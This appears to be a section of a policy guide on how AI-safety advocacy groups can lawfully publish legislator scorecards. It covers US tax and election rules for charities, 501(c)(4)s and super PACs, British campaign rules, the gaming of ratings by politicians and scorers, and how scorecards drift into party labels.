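Congress banned charities from election campaigning in 1954 but did not fully define campaigning. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) clarifies the ban through rulings on typical cases. One of these, *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978), covers four kinds of voter education.

| What the charity publishes | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Votes of every member of Congress on a wide range of subjects, without comment | Yes |
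| Answers from all candidates for governor to neutral questions on a wide variety of issues | Yes |
| A similar guide in which some questions show bias | No |
| Incumbents' votes on land conservation only, distributed widely during a campaign | No |

An AI scorecard most resembles the land conservation guide, which was factual and endorsed nobody. The IRS still concluded that the guide's focus on one subject showed a purpose other than nonpartisan education. It would probably conclude the same about a charity that released an accurate table of votes on AI to the general public in October.

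The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 80-282* (1980) leaves more room. A charity planned to print the votes of all members of Congress on issues it cared about, and to show whether each vote matched its own position. The IRS allowed this, even though the format was not neutral, because the charity took several precautions:

- It covered every incumbent and did not identify those running again.
- It did not compare incumbents with challengers or comment on anyone's fitness for office.
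- It warned readers that a few votes are a limited basis for judging a legislator.
- It published after the session ended, without regard to the election calendar.
- It sent the results only to its usual few thousand readers nationwide.

An AI charity can copy most of this list. The small readership is hard to copy, because a free web page can reach any number of voters in a contested district. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a charity may turn the votes into a letter grade. The IRS's *Election Year Issues*, a 2002 training text, suggests that it may not. It treats rating candidates as prohibited even when the rating is nonpartisan, and cites a 1988 appeals court decision against New York City's bar association.

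The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) lists seven factors that distinguish issue advocacy from campaigning. Four concern the message: whether it identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's position, mentions voting, or raises an issue that divides the candidates. Three concern timing: how close the election is, whether the message is part of a regular series, and whether it is timed to an outside event such as a scheduled vote.

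Two of the ruling's examples show how much timing matters. A university could name a senator in newspaper ads shortly before his primary and urge him to support a college bill, because the Senate was about to vote on it and education had not become an issue in the race. An education group could not run radio ads asking listeners to tell their governor what they thought of underfunded schools, because no vote was coming and the governor's opponent had made school funding an issue.

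Leaving out names reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The Center for Humane Technology's voter guide lets readers grade candidates themselves, which is probably safer than publishing grades. But the 2007 ruling also went against a charity whose director named no candidate. He told a dinner audience that their district needed mass transit, the main issue between two state senate candidates, and urged them to use their power at the polls.

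A charity also has to work out who counts as a candidate. According to *Election Year Issues*, someone can be a candidate without announcing a campaign or wanting to run. Mario Cuomo counted as one in 1992 because a committee was urging New Hampshire voters to write in his name, although he had said he was not running. Press speculation alone doesn't make someone a candidate. A charity that comments on possible presidential contenders in 2027 should therefore check whether anyone has started a campaign to draft them.

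### Why a charity should not ask for pledges

The IRS is stricter about pledges than about voting records. *Rev. Rul. 76-456* (1976) concerns an organization that wrote a code of fair campaign practices and publicized the need for it. The IRS accepted the organization as a charity because it did not ask candidates to sign the code. Asking them would have been campaigning, since publishing who had signed or refused could influence voters.

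The organization in the ruling was nonpartisan, and hardly any voter opposes fair campaigning. A pledge on AI audits would divide candidates much more, so an AI charity has an even weaker case for asking candidates to sign. Opening the pledge to every candidate doesn't solve the problem. The ruling is old, but the IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* still listed it in July 2026.

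A charity can write a model policy and explain it to the public, as the 1976 organization did with its code. It can also ask sitting legislators to vote for a pending bill, but this is lobbying, which has its own limits. The riskiest approach is asking candidates during a campaign to sign a promise about what they will do in the next term.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The ban still applies, though news reports about churches may have led some charities to think it is gone. In July 2025, the IRS agreed to a settlement that would have let two Texas churches discuss candidates with their congregations during services. On March 31, 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case because federal law bars courts from blocking a tax in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). He did not rule on whether the ban violates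 free speech.

The churches appealed, and in September the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with them (Accounting Today, *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case*, 2026). The court had not ruled by mid-October (The Pathway, *Regardless of legal indecision, few pastors want to endorse candidates in services*, 2026).

A secular AI charity would gain little from a win for the churches. The settlement covered only the two churches, and the Treasury's planned guidance is for houses of worship. The Free Speech Fairness Act would help more, because it would let any 501(c)(3) make political statements in the course of its normal work if the added cost was very small. Members have introduced the bill several times since the 2015–16 session, but Congress has not passed it.

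Enforcement is rare. The Congressional Research Service cites 205 charities investigated for campaigning from fiscal year 2010 through 2017, or about 26 a year. KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026) describes lax enforcement under both parties. The IRS (2008) reported that it found violations in over two thirds of the groups it examined, but warned most of them and proposed ending the exemption in only a few cases. Excise taxes are a more common penalty than losing the exemption, according to National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026).

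These numbers shouldn't reassure an AI charity much, because its opponents include well-funded companies with a reason to file complaints, and government policy can change quickly. In December 2024, the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the churches' case, but the following year it was supporting a settlement with them.

### What a 501(c)(4) can add

A 501(c)(4) may publish grades, endorse candidates and collect pledges. Treasury regulations require it to work primarily for social welfare, which doesn't include campaigning, but the IRS confirmed in 1981 that these groups may campaign as a secondary activity. The rules set no exact percentage for how much campaigning is allowed, so a group that plans to spend close to half its budget on elections needs legal advice first.

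In return, its donors can't deduct their gifts. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1983 when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. In the court's view, Congress had only declined to subsidize the charity's lobbying through the tax code and had not silenced the charity.

Many causes therefore use linked organizations. The charity does research and public education, the 501(c)(4) rates candidates and asks for pledges, and a super PAC pays for election ads. ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's 501(c)(4) affiliate, follows this pattern by inviting all federal candidates to sign its Cancer Promise. It doesn't endorse candidates or contribute to campaigns. A charity that sent out the same promise would probably conflict with the 1976 ruling.

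The 501(c)(4) has to be separate from the charity in practice. It needs its own bank account and should pay its share of rent and salaries, because if the charity provided staff time for free, it would be spending charity money on an election. Under the 2007 ruling, the charity is also responsible for the links it chooses to put on its website. It could therefore break the law by adding a button reading "See how your candidates scored" that leads to the 501(c)(4)'s page, even though the page itself is lawful.

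### Express advocacy and coordination

Federal election law applies to all of these groups. Express advocacy is a message that urges people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate. The 1995 definition from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), reproduced in *Election Year Issues*, includes "vote Pro-Life" beside a list of candidates described as pro-life. By the same logic, "Vote for AI safety" above a table of green and red lights would be express advocacy, while the table alone probably would not. A 501(c)(4) can publish either, but it must report to the FEC when it spends larger sums on express advocacy. The IRS refuses to use this test for charities, so removing the slogan doesn't make the table safe for a 501(c)(3).

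Coordination means working with a campaign on spending that is supposed to be independent. The FEC treats a coordinated ad as a gift to the candidate, and a super PAC may not give to candidates. eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, as it stood in August 2026, sets three conditions: someone other than the campaign pays, the message has certain content, and the payer and campaign have certain kinds of contact.

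The content condition is easy to meet near an election. A paid mailing or newspaper ad qualifies if it names a House or Senate candidate and reaches the candidate's voters in the last 90 days before the election, even if it endorses nobody. For the November 7, 2028 election, that period starts on August 9. The definition covers paid ads on other sites but generally not pages that a group posts on its own website.

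A group therefore has to control its contact with campaigns. An ad is coordinated if a candidate requests it, or if the group suggests it and the candidate agrees. It is also coordinated if the candidate is materially involved in decisions about its content, audience or timing, or if the group learns of the campaign's plans or needs in a substantial discussion and that information is material to the ad. The last two rules have an exception for information from public sources. Sharing a consultant can also count as coordination if the consultant worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on the campaign's plans or needs.

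These rules affect the sensible practice of sending draft entries to legislators for correction. An office that points out a missed roll call is supplying public information. But if the office rewrites the entry and the group then mails it to voters in September, the mailing may count as a coordinated communication. The group should ask only about facts and say nothing about where it will distribute the scorecard. Another FEC rule, 11 CFR 114.4, restricts coordination with candidates over the contents and distribution of voting records and voter guides.

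### Questionnaires and super PAC spending

A super PAC may use a candidate's answers to decide whom to support. Under a safe harbor in the FEC's coordination rule, a candidate's reply to a question about policy positions doesn't count as coordination unless it discusses campaign plans, projects, activities or needs.

| Question on the form | Inside the safe harbor? |
|---|---|
| Would you vote to require outside audits of frontier models? | Yes |
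| Would you accept preemption in exchange for audits? | Yes |
| How will you use AI as an issue in your campaign? | No |
| Which voters most need to hear about your position? | No |

The 2024 form from End Citizens United mixes policy questions with questions about the campaign. It asks how candidates plan to engage voters on money in politics, and it requests the names of their polling, television and digital consultants. A PAC that gives directly to candidates has ordinary reasons to ask, and the answers don't make a later ad coordinated unless the group uses them in a way that matters to the ad. But a super PAC that had the answers would find it hard to show that it had ignored them, so an AI group should leave such questions out.

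Publishing the answers gives further protection, because the super PAC's staff can then rely on the same public information as everyone else. They should not call the campaign to follow up, since a conversation about audits can easily turn to which ads would help.

No one should offer money for an answer or a signature. Federal bribery law (18 U.S.C. 201) makes it a crime to corruptly offer a member of Congress anything of value to influence an official act, and campaign support can qualify. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an official commits extortion by taking a campaign contribution in return for an explicit promise about an official act. A signed pledge to vote for an audit bill is an explicit promise, and offering money for the signature would tie that promise to a payment. The law may treat challengers differently because they don't hold office yet,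 but groups shouldn't rely on that.

A group may still support candidates because they already agree with it. The form should not mention spending, the staff who discuss answers should not discuss money, and the super PAC should make its choices after the answers are final.

### Britain

British charities have somewhat more freedom to question candidates but may not support or oppose them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published its main guidance on campaigning, CC9, in 2008 and updated it in 2022. A charity may press for a change in the law that serves its purposes, and it may ask candidates for their views on AI and publish the replies to inform debate. Grading the replies from A to F would be much harder to defend, because readers could reasonably take an A as support.

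Groups that are not charities may recommend candidates, but election law limits their spending. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 covers public campaigning that people would reasonably see as intended to influence votes for parties or for types of candidate, including candidates who hold a particular opinion. Publishing a scorecard and telling voters to back MPs with good grades on AI fits that description. The AI Safety Voter Alliance, which asks supporters in its stronger pledge to vote as its scorecard recommends, would have to count such spending towards the limits.

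At the July 2024 general election, a group had to register with the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning across the UK. Groups that spent more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, also had to report their spending. Paid staff time counted as spending. A group campaigning for or against one candidate in a constituency could spend only £700 without permission from the candidate's agent. These figures can change, so a group should check the current ones before each election.

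The spending limits apply for the year before a general election, so if a prime minister calls one early, they can cover money a group spent before the election was announced. Rishi Sunak announced the 2024 election on May 22, but the regulated period had begun the previous July. A British group should therefore record what it spends on a scorecard from the start, even if no election seems likely.

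### A small charity's September scorecard

Suppose the Frontier Audit Project, the invented group that wants outside audits of AI systems, is an American 501(c)(3) with four staff and a budget of $400,000. It wants to publish a scorecard in September 2028 that grades every House member and challenger, prints their answers to a questionnaire on AI, and lists those who have signed its pledge.

The charity can't safely publish this scorecard. It would identify candidates, approve or disapprove of their positions, and appear two months before the election. In some races, AI would be an issue on which the candidates differ. The scorecard would also be a first edition rather than part of a regular series, and its release wouldn't be timed to a scheduled legislative vote. Six of the seven factors in the 2007 ruling would therefore count against it, even if the text never mentioned voting. The IRS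 doesn't simply count factors, but the charity would have a weak defense.

Moving the scorecard to January 2029 helps a great deal. Following the 1980 ruling, the charity could print every incumbent's votes after the session ends and mark whether each vote matched the charity's position. It would leave out challengers, letter grades and any mention of who had won or lost, and it would publish a new scorecard every January.

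In September, the charity could still ask the public to contact senators about an audit bill if the Senate had scheduled a vote on it and AI had not become an issue between the candidates. This is lobbying, and a charity that has opted into the spending test Congress created in 1976 may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on it. The project could therefore spend $80,000 on lobbying, a quarter of which, $20,000, could go to appeals to the public. The charity could also suggest one neutral question on AI to a civic group whose voter guide covers many subjects.

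The September scorecard itself needs a separate 501(c)(4), with its own money.

| Plan | Who can do it | What to ask a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what each AI bill would do | The charity | Does any passage count as lobbying? |
| Print all incumbents' votes every January | The charity | Does a public website go beyond the small readership in the 1980 ruling? |
| Grade incumbents and challengers in September | A 501(c)(4) | How should it pay for staff it shares with the charity? |
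| Publish answers to a questionnaire on AI alone | A 501(c)(4) | Do all the questions stay within the FEC safe harbor? |
| Ask candidates to sign a pledge | A 501(c)(4) | Could anyone read the request as an offer of support in return? |
| Run ads for candidates with good answers | A super PAC | Which staff and consultants must it keep apart from the campaigns? |

For a small charity, setting up a 501(c)(4) may cost more than one scorecard is worth. Giving the idea to an existing advocacy group would be cheaper, as long as the charity doesn't pay for the work.

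The project should get the legal advice in writing before it spends anything. *Election Year Issues* explains that managers who rely on a reasoned written opinion ordinarily escape the excise tax on campaign spending even if the opinion turns out to be wrong, but the charity still has to pay.

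## How do politicians and scorers game ratings, and what limits it?

A scorecard can comply with every election law and still give good grades to politicians who are unlikely to enact the policy the group wants. Politicians game a rating when they raise their grades without becoming more likely to enact that policy. Scorers can also game it by bending their own rules to favor someone. Both can happen without bad faith. For example, an office that signs every popular AI bill to please constituents may score well even if nobody there has a view on audits.

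### Cheap ways to earn a grade

The easiest way for politicians to game a rating is to cosponsor a bill that leaders will never bring to a vote. By March 2026, members of Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and The Texas Tribune reported that they had stalled because Republican leaders showed no interest in federal regulation. A member could cosponsor almost any of them without expecting to vote on it.

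A politician's vote for a bill that has no chance of becoming law can be a poor guide to how they will vote when a similar bill does. In December 2015, the Senate voted to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, knowing that President Obama would veto the bill. In July 2017, when the president wanted to sign a repeal, seven Republican senators voted against a similar bill. Six of the seven had voted yes in 2015, so a scorecard from that year would have listed them as reliable supporters of repeal.

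A politician can also vote yes once the result is certain, as Ted Cruz did in the 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium. In a close vote, leaders may still change the result during voting. In May 2016, the House voted on an amendment to protect LGBT employees of federal contractors. Republican leaders stalled while they persuaded a few defectors to switch, and the amendment failed 212–213 (Yee, 2016, *Dems Shout 'Shame' after LGBT Amendment Fails*). The final tally doesn't show who switched. Leaders with votes to spare can instead let a vulnerable member vote the popular way.

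It is harder to score a politician who weakens a bill and then supports it, as Governor Kathy Hochul did with New York's RAISE Act. A scorecard that only asked whether she signed the act would give her full marks. One that scored only the negotiation would rate her the same as a governor who had vetoed the bill, although New York now has a law on frontier developers. A scorer can't determine whether Hochul thought the original bill was unworkable, as she may have, but can list the signature and the lost provisions as separate items.

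Vague answers can satisfy opposing sides. A PAC aligned with Public First Action, which wants states to keep their power over AI, spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Republican House candidate in Texas. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform rules across the country, with safeguards, and would help turn President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The PAC may have known her views and backed her for other reasons, but she would have counted as a yes on a questionnaire whose only question was whether she supported safeguards.

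Statements are also easy to change just before publication, and some offices ask for a better label, as Democratic press staff did with the NOTUS database. But a late change isn't always gaming. Gavin Newsom ordered work on a kill switch after vetoing one, and whatever his motive, state agencies now have to produce recommendations. Groups want politicians to change their minds, so they should credit an official act like his order and be slower to credit a new statement.

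### What a cosponsorship signals

Political scientists take cosponsorship more seriously than the repeal votes might suggest. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, argue that cosponsoring a bill makes a member's promise to support it credible, and predict that members will rarely back out if the bill reaches a floor vote. Koger (2003), in *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House*, drew on interviews with members and staff to explain how cosponsorship works as a signal.

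A signature can be a real commitment, but it requires nothing further of the signer when no vote is coming. Its value to a scorer depends on how many opponents also sign. Suppose 40 of 100 senators would vote for an audit bill and 60 would vote against it. If 60 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents cosponsor it, the bill has 24 sincere cosponsors and 6 insincere ones. A given cosponsor then has an 80 percent chance of voting yes.

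Now suppose a popular scorecard starts giving points for cosponsoring the bill, and 40 percent of the opponents sign to get them. The bill then has 24 sincere cosponsors and 24 insincere ones. The points have made a signature weaker evidence of support, because there is now only a 50 percent chance that a signer is sincere.

Groups also influence who signs a bill. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) studies the letters that members send one another to seek support for bills. It finds that early in the process, endorsements from well-connected groups were a strong cue for members with limited information. A member who signs a bill because a trusted group endorsed it may know little about it. The signature still helps the bill, but it is weak evidence of what the member will do when an opposing group lobbies against the bill.

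Support for a bill is harder to fake when showing it annoys party leaders. In the House, a discharge petition forces a bill to the floor if 218 members sign it, and the names are public. A majority-party member who signs one for an audit bill defies the leaders who control committee seats, and has to vote on the bill if the petition succeeds. That signature deserves several times the credit of an ordinary cosponsorship.

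### Gaming by leaders and industry groups

Leaders can distort a scorecard by choosing which votes take place. In March 2019, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, called a vote on the Green New Deal, a Democratic climate resolution that he opposed, to put Democrats on record. The motion failed 0–57, with 43 senators voting "present" in protest, including several who had cosponsored the resolution. The tally wrongly suggests that the resolution had no support in the Senate. A leader who opposes AI audits could similarly call a vote on banning superintelligence, which would divide safety groups' allies.

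Avoiding a vote can work just as well. If a bill never reaches the floor, members who signed it keep their good grades, and members who would have voted against it never have to reveal their opposition.

Industry groups can compete with a safety group's ratings. The firearms trade association NSSF already grades members of Congress, and an AI trade group could give an A to candidates who support "national AI safeguards" that consist of voluntary guidelines and preemption of state laws. Those candidates could truthfully advertise an A on AI safeguards, and few voters would look up what the safeguards were.

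An endorsement of a weak bill could do more damage than a rival rating, because it gives uninformed members a reason to sign that bill instead of a stricter one. A safety group can respond with a one-page comparison of what each bill requires. It should also publish its objections before members sign, since deducting points for signing without warning will look like a trap.

### The scorer's own temptations

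A group that picks which votes to score after seeing the results has a lot of control over members' grades. If a session has ten votes on AI and the group scores five, it can choose them in 252 ways. A member who took the group's side on five of the ten could get anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on which five it scored. Dropping even one vote can help an ally. A member who sided with the group on three of five scored votes gets 60 percent, but 75 percent if the group leaves out one of the two votes on which they disagreed.

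The temptation to inflate a grade is probably greatest with committee chairs, who decide whether an audit bill gets a hearing and may stop taking the group's calls after an F. Allies in the less friendly party are valuable for similar reasons. In 2016 the Human Rights Campaign, an LGBT rights group, endorsed Senator Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, although its own scorecard gave his Democratic opponent, Tammy Duckworth, a higher score. It withdrew the endorsement shortly before the election, after Kirk made a remark about Duckworth's family in a debate. The endorsement was open to criticism because readers could compare it with the scores. A group that wants to reward a useful ally should endorse them and explain why, without changing their grade.

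Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says it gave Public First Action $20 million. Any group with a donor like that has to decide how to grade a legislator who votes for a rule the donor opposes. The group should name its large donors beside the grades and describe any scored bill that would affect those donors.

A match between grades and campaign money is weak evidence that a scorer is biased. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI PACs are spending on candidates who already agree with them. If so, good grades and money would go to the same people even if the scorer were honest. A grade that rises soon after a donation, with no new vote or bill to explain it, would be better evidence of bias.

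### What happened to politicians under scrutiny

Two large field experiments tested whether scorecards change what legislators do. Both found little improvement and some signs of harm.

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, worked with the online newspaper VietnamNet to publish web pages on 144 randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, with another 318 delegates as controls. During the June 2010 session, each page had a scorecard, updated daily, with the delegate's speeches, questions to ministers and criticisms of government policy. The scorecard also compared the delegate with the highest, average and lowest performers.

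On average, the scorecards made no detectable difference. But the researchers expected a stronger effect where more people could read the pages, so they compared provinces by internet subscriptions per 100 residents. Their estimate of the change in questions per delegate was roughly

0.27 − 0.18 × subscriptions.

This effect is close to zero at the average of about 1.3 subscriptions, but at 8, roughly the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, it is a drop of about one question. The share of questions that criticized the government also fell by about 12 percentage points relative to the controls. Delegates in those places gave more speeches in debates on legislation, which rarely embarrassed ministers, so they seem to have moved their effort to something visible and safe.

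Delegates with scorecards were also about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats in 2011. Malesky and colleagues attribute this mainly to party officials, who renominated fewer of them, and found no sign that voters reacted.

The evidence for the finding about internet access is weaker than the evidence for the average result, because the researchers randomized the scorecards but not internet subscriptions. Delegates from the two big cities may differ from others in ways that the statistical controls missed. The effects were also smaller when the researchers compared the session with each delegate's average over five earlier ones. Anderson, a World Bank economist, disputed the paper's pessimism in a reply titled *Sunshine works*.

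For *Policing Politicians*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2012) worked with a local organization in Uganda whose scorecard graded all 319 elected MPs on plenary sessions, committee work and service to constituents. A lottery selected 147 MPs for workshops where the organization would present their grades to local people. In December 2007, every MP learned who had been selected.

The selected MPs did not improve. By 2010, they ranked 4.7 percentile points lower than the others on plenary work and 1.1 points higher on constituency service, and neither difference was statistically significant. The workshops didn't affect reelection either. MPs who had just reached a higher letter grade did no better at the polls than those who had just missed it, so the letters themselves probably didn't sway voters.

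The selected constituencies showed weak signs of harm to public services. About 52 percent of their households had piped or borehole water, compared with 60 percent elsewhere. MPs might have neglected local problems to do work that earned points, as a Ghanaian minister had warned. But Humphreys and Weinstein tested seven measures of services, and if the tests were independent, luck alone would produce at least one result this strong 30 percent of the time.

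Some MPs attacked the scorecard instead of improving their scores. They told local officials not to cooperate or had police stop the workshops. The opposition leader first welcomed the project and later called it propaganda against his members. The organizers held workshops for 89 of the 108 constituency MPs they had planned to cover.

### Why good politicians may conform

Humphreys and Weinstein also built a model that shows how scrutiny can worsen the behavior of well-meaning politicians. In the model, one action is usually good for constituents, and voters reward it. Occasionally the same action is bad for constituents, but only the politician knows. On AI, the action might be voting for a safety bill, and the exception might be a bill with a serious flaw.

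Suppose voters see how she voted correctly with probability 1 − *ε* and incorrectly with probability *ε*, and reelect her if they think she voted for the bill. A yes vote then raises her chance of reelection by

(1 − *ε*) − *ε* = 1 − 2*ε*.

Suppose reelection is worth 1 to her and doing what is best for constituents is worth *θ*. She votes for the flawed bill if *θ* is less than 1 − 2*ε*. When voters are badly informed, with *ε* at 0.4, she votes against it if *θ* is above 0.2. When a clear scorecard cuts *ε* to 0.1, she votes against it only if *θ* is above 0.8.

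The same pressure makes indifferent politicians vote for good bills, so the model doesn't imply that scorecards do more harm than good. But it suggests that a group should print a short explanation from any member who opposes a scored bill, especially if that member has proposed a different way to require audits.

### How far the experiments apply to Congress and Parliament

Malesky and colleagues limit their warning to places like Vietnam, a one-party state, where voters can't punish politicians at the polls. Party leaders in the US and Britain also punish dissent, so a prominent grade could make a Republican who worries about AI speak more cautiously. But that Republican can win votes by dissenting, which a Vietnamese delegate could hardly do.

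Uganda is a closer comparison. Only 132 of the 228 incumbents who ran in 2011 won, although the median winning margin was 19 points. A later experiment there found that giving constituents scorecards improved local politicians' performance, but only in competitive constituencies (Grossman and Michelitch, 2016, *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections*). The study covered around 400 politicians in 20 districts, according to EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*. By analogy, an AI scorecard might have little effect on a House member in a safe seat unless primary voters care about it.

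Neither country's scorecard graded legislators on whether they supported a particular policy, so the experiments are better evidence about gaming than about whether a rating can win votes for an audit bill. American legislators already have public voting records and dozens of ratings, so one more would add less scrutiny than the Vietnamese pages did.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Gaming | Countermeasure | Cost |
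|---|---|---|
| Signing bills that won't move | Give little credit for signatures and more for costly acts | Favors members with the power to act |
| Voting yes when the result is safe | Score an earlier, closer vote on the same issue | Leaves fewer items |
| Weakening a bill, then supporting it | Subtract points for the weakening amendment | The scorer has to judge which compromises were necessary |
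| Giving vague answers | Mark them "unclear" and print them | Leaves more candidates without a grade |
| Changing position at the last minute | Set a cutoff date and print later statements unscored | Sincere converts wait for the next edition |
| Staging or avoiding votes | Announce what would make a vote unscorable | Leaves the scorer some discretion |
| Favoring allies or donors | Have an outside panel check the grades | Takes time and money |

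Publishing the rules helps offices plan which items to collect, but secret rules are worse because nobody can check them and legislators can't respond to a standard they don't know. It is better to choose measures that are hard to manipulate even when everyone understands them. Uganda's scorecard measured an MP's initiative by how many lines other MPs spoke about an item the MP had introduced, so an MP couldn't raise this score just by talking. An AI group could similarly give the author of an audit bill extra credit for cosponsors from the other party.

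A rating that penalizes weakening amendments needs to define "weakening" narrowly. Replacing mandatory audits with voluntary ones clearly weakens a bill, but raising the size threshold to exempt small developers may not, and it could win the votes the bill needs to pass. A group could publish a short list of provisions it considers essential and penalize only attempts to remove them.

Advance notice puts the most pressure on legislators. In June 2012, the National Rifle Association announced that it would score a House vote on holding Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt of Congress. Seventeen Democrats voted for contempt, and more than a hundred others walked out without voting. Many of the 17 represented conservative districts, so the notice may have moved only a few of them. Notice alone isn't enough. Ugandan MPs had roughly two years' notice of the workshops, which gave them time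 to improve, according to a policy brief by Humphreys and Weinstein (2012).

The drawback of announcing scored votes in advance is that leaders learn which ones to manipulate. Suppose a group announces in January that it will score final passage of the Frontier Act. A hostile leader can make the bill's audits voluntary before calling the vote, so that every member who supports the weakened bill earns points. A friendly leader can schedule a vote on a bill that has no chance in the other chamber, only to give vulnerable colleagues a good grade.

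Giving notice in two stages reduces this risk. In January, the group publishes the provisions it will reward or oppose. It announces which vote it will score only when the text is nearly final, and the notice identifies the version. If leaders change an essential provision afterward, the notice lapses and the group lists the vote without scoring it. The later notice gives members less time to respond to pressure. Leaders who want to protect members can also deliberately change the text late to prevent a vote from being scored, though the group can at least report that they did so.

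Appeals need a public record, because otherwise the offices with the most persistent staff get the best grades. A dated log for Paul Reyes, the invented House member, might look like this:

| Date | Request from his office | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Excuse a missed vote, with a hospital letter | Accepted, grade recalculated |
| March 9 | Change "voted against mandatory audits" to "supports innovation" | Refused, because the vote is correct |
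| March 11 | Credit a statement made on March 10 | Printed beside the grade, not scored |

The log should also record corrections the group makes without a request. Some offices may be less willing to report errors if their messages become public, so the group can summarize requests and leave out private details such as a diagnosis.

An outside panel can check whether the rating group favors its friends. Panelists could regrade thirty records with the names and parties removed, using only the published rules. If the group's grades for committee chairs and allies averaged half a letter higher than the panel's, while its other grades matched, the group would have to explain or correct the difference. Panelists will still recognize some famous records, and a panel that the group appoints and pays isn't fully independent. Publishing both sets of grades side by side lets readers judge any disagreement.

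## How can a scorecard avoid becoming a party label?

Even a scorecard with honest rules and careful grading can end up showing voters little more than a politician's party. Usually, one party's members really do score higher at first, so the group publishing the scorecard endorses and funds mostly them. Members of the other party start to see the group as an opponent, and their offices stop answering its questionnaires or correcting its drafts. Their scores then fall further, which gives the group even less reason to support them.

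This last drop can happen without anyone changing their mind about policy. Suppose a scorecard has three votes and two questionnaire answers, and a Republican agrees with the group on one vote and both answers, so she scores 3 of 5. If her office stops replying and the group counts silence as opposition, she scores 1 of 5.

### How earlier ratings sorted the parties

The liberal ADA and the conservative ACA helped popularize percentage scores, and Charnock argues from their archives that both used the scores to push liberals and conservatives into separate parties. Each group gave campaign help to incumbents it rated highly, but the ADA favored liberal Democrats over Republicans, and the ACA increasingly preferred conservative Republicans. They also used low scores to discourage members who didn't fit their party. Prominent political scientists of the time also wanted clearly different parties,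 which they thought would be more accountable.

Labor's Non-Partisan League had already tried something similar in July 1938, when it announced its opposition to about 40 House members, 26 of them Democrats, and its support for about 42, only one of them a Republican. It was mostly trying to change the party it already preferred. All 48 members of Congress whom the ADA named as having perfect liberal scores in 1957 were Democrats.

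The choice of items could change a whole faction's scores. When the ADA's predecessor rated Congress in 1942, ten of the 20 votes it counted were on foreign affairs. In 1944, only three of 18 were. Charnock calculates that the average score of southern Democrats in the House fell from 76 to 53 percent. Georgia's House delegation fell from 75 to 46 percent with the same members. Some of them may have moved to the right, but the group had also counted fewer votes on foreign affairs, where they agreed with it.

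A bad score can eventually become something to boast about, and then it puts no pressure on the politician who received it. In 1960, a Michigan Republican who had received 97 percent from the conservative ACA joked that he would console himself for the missing 3 percent with his zero from the liberal ADA.

### Environmental scores

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) has rated Congress on the environment since 1970, and its recent scores nearly match party membership. In 2016, House Republicans voted with the LCV 5 percent of the time and House Democrats 94 percent, while the Senate averages were 14 and 96 percent (SEJ's *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*). That Congress was the most polarized in the scorecard's 46 years. Republican averages were even lower in 2015, at 3 percent in the House and 5 percent in the Senate (SEJ's *Greens Vote Scorecard Slams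 ‘Relentless Attacks’ On Environment In 2015*).

These averages are enough to calculate how little a House member's score adds to the party label. Suppose the two parties are the same size. The overall average is then 49.5, and each party's average is 44.5 points away from it. Statisticians measure spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the gap between the parties contributes

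44.5² ≈ 1,980.

Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 49.5 can't have a total variance above

49.5 × 50.5 ≈ 2,500,

which would require every member to score exactly 0 or 100. Party therefore accounts for at least 1,980 ÷ 2,500, or 79 percent, of the variation in scores. An AI group can run the same check on a draft scorecard before publishing it.

Much of the gap reflects real disagreement between the parties about environmental law, but LCV's choices probably widen it. Its rules leave out consensus votes except in rare circumstances, as they already did in the League of Conservation Voters' *2008 LCV Scorecard* (2008). This makes sense for a group that wants votes that distinguish legislators from one another, but it also removes most of the votes on which the parties agreed.

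The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) also scores votes on issues other than the environment. Its *2025 Scorecard Report* covers a record 66 votes, including some on voter registration, reopening the government and confirming nominees, and counts passage of the Republican budget bill twice. A Republican who wanted more clean energy but supported her party's voter registration bill would lose points for that vote on an environmental scorecard. *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (Cama, 2026) reports that 118 Democrats scored 100 percent that year.

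Republicans have also had little reason to try for a better score. Their average rose from 8 percent in 2018 to just under 13 percent in 2019, and an LCV vice president told the press the new figure was "shameful" (The Hill's *Both parties see gains on environmental scorecard*). Although 13 percent is low, a Republican office could reasonably conclude from that response that a few more good votes would earn it nothing.

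Other interest groups have also polarized. The political scientist Jesse Crosson told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that interest groups' positions clustered in the middle from the 1970s to the 1990s, without the two separate peaks common in American politics today. But *Politicizing Pluralism* finds that this polarization is not universal, so a new group may be able to avoid it.

### Where AI stands

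The parties are not yet as divided on AI as they are on the environment. Most Republicans in the NOTUS database were positive about AI and most Democrats were critical, but those labels don't separate views on frontier safety from views on other AI issues. Several of the main federal safety bills have Republican authors or coauthors, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has also introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

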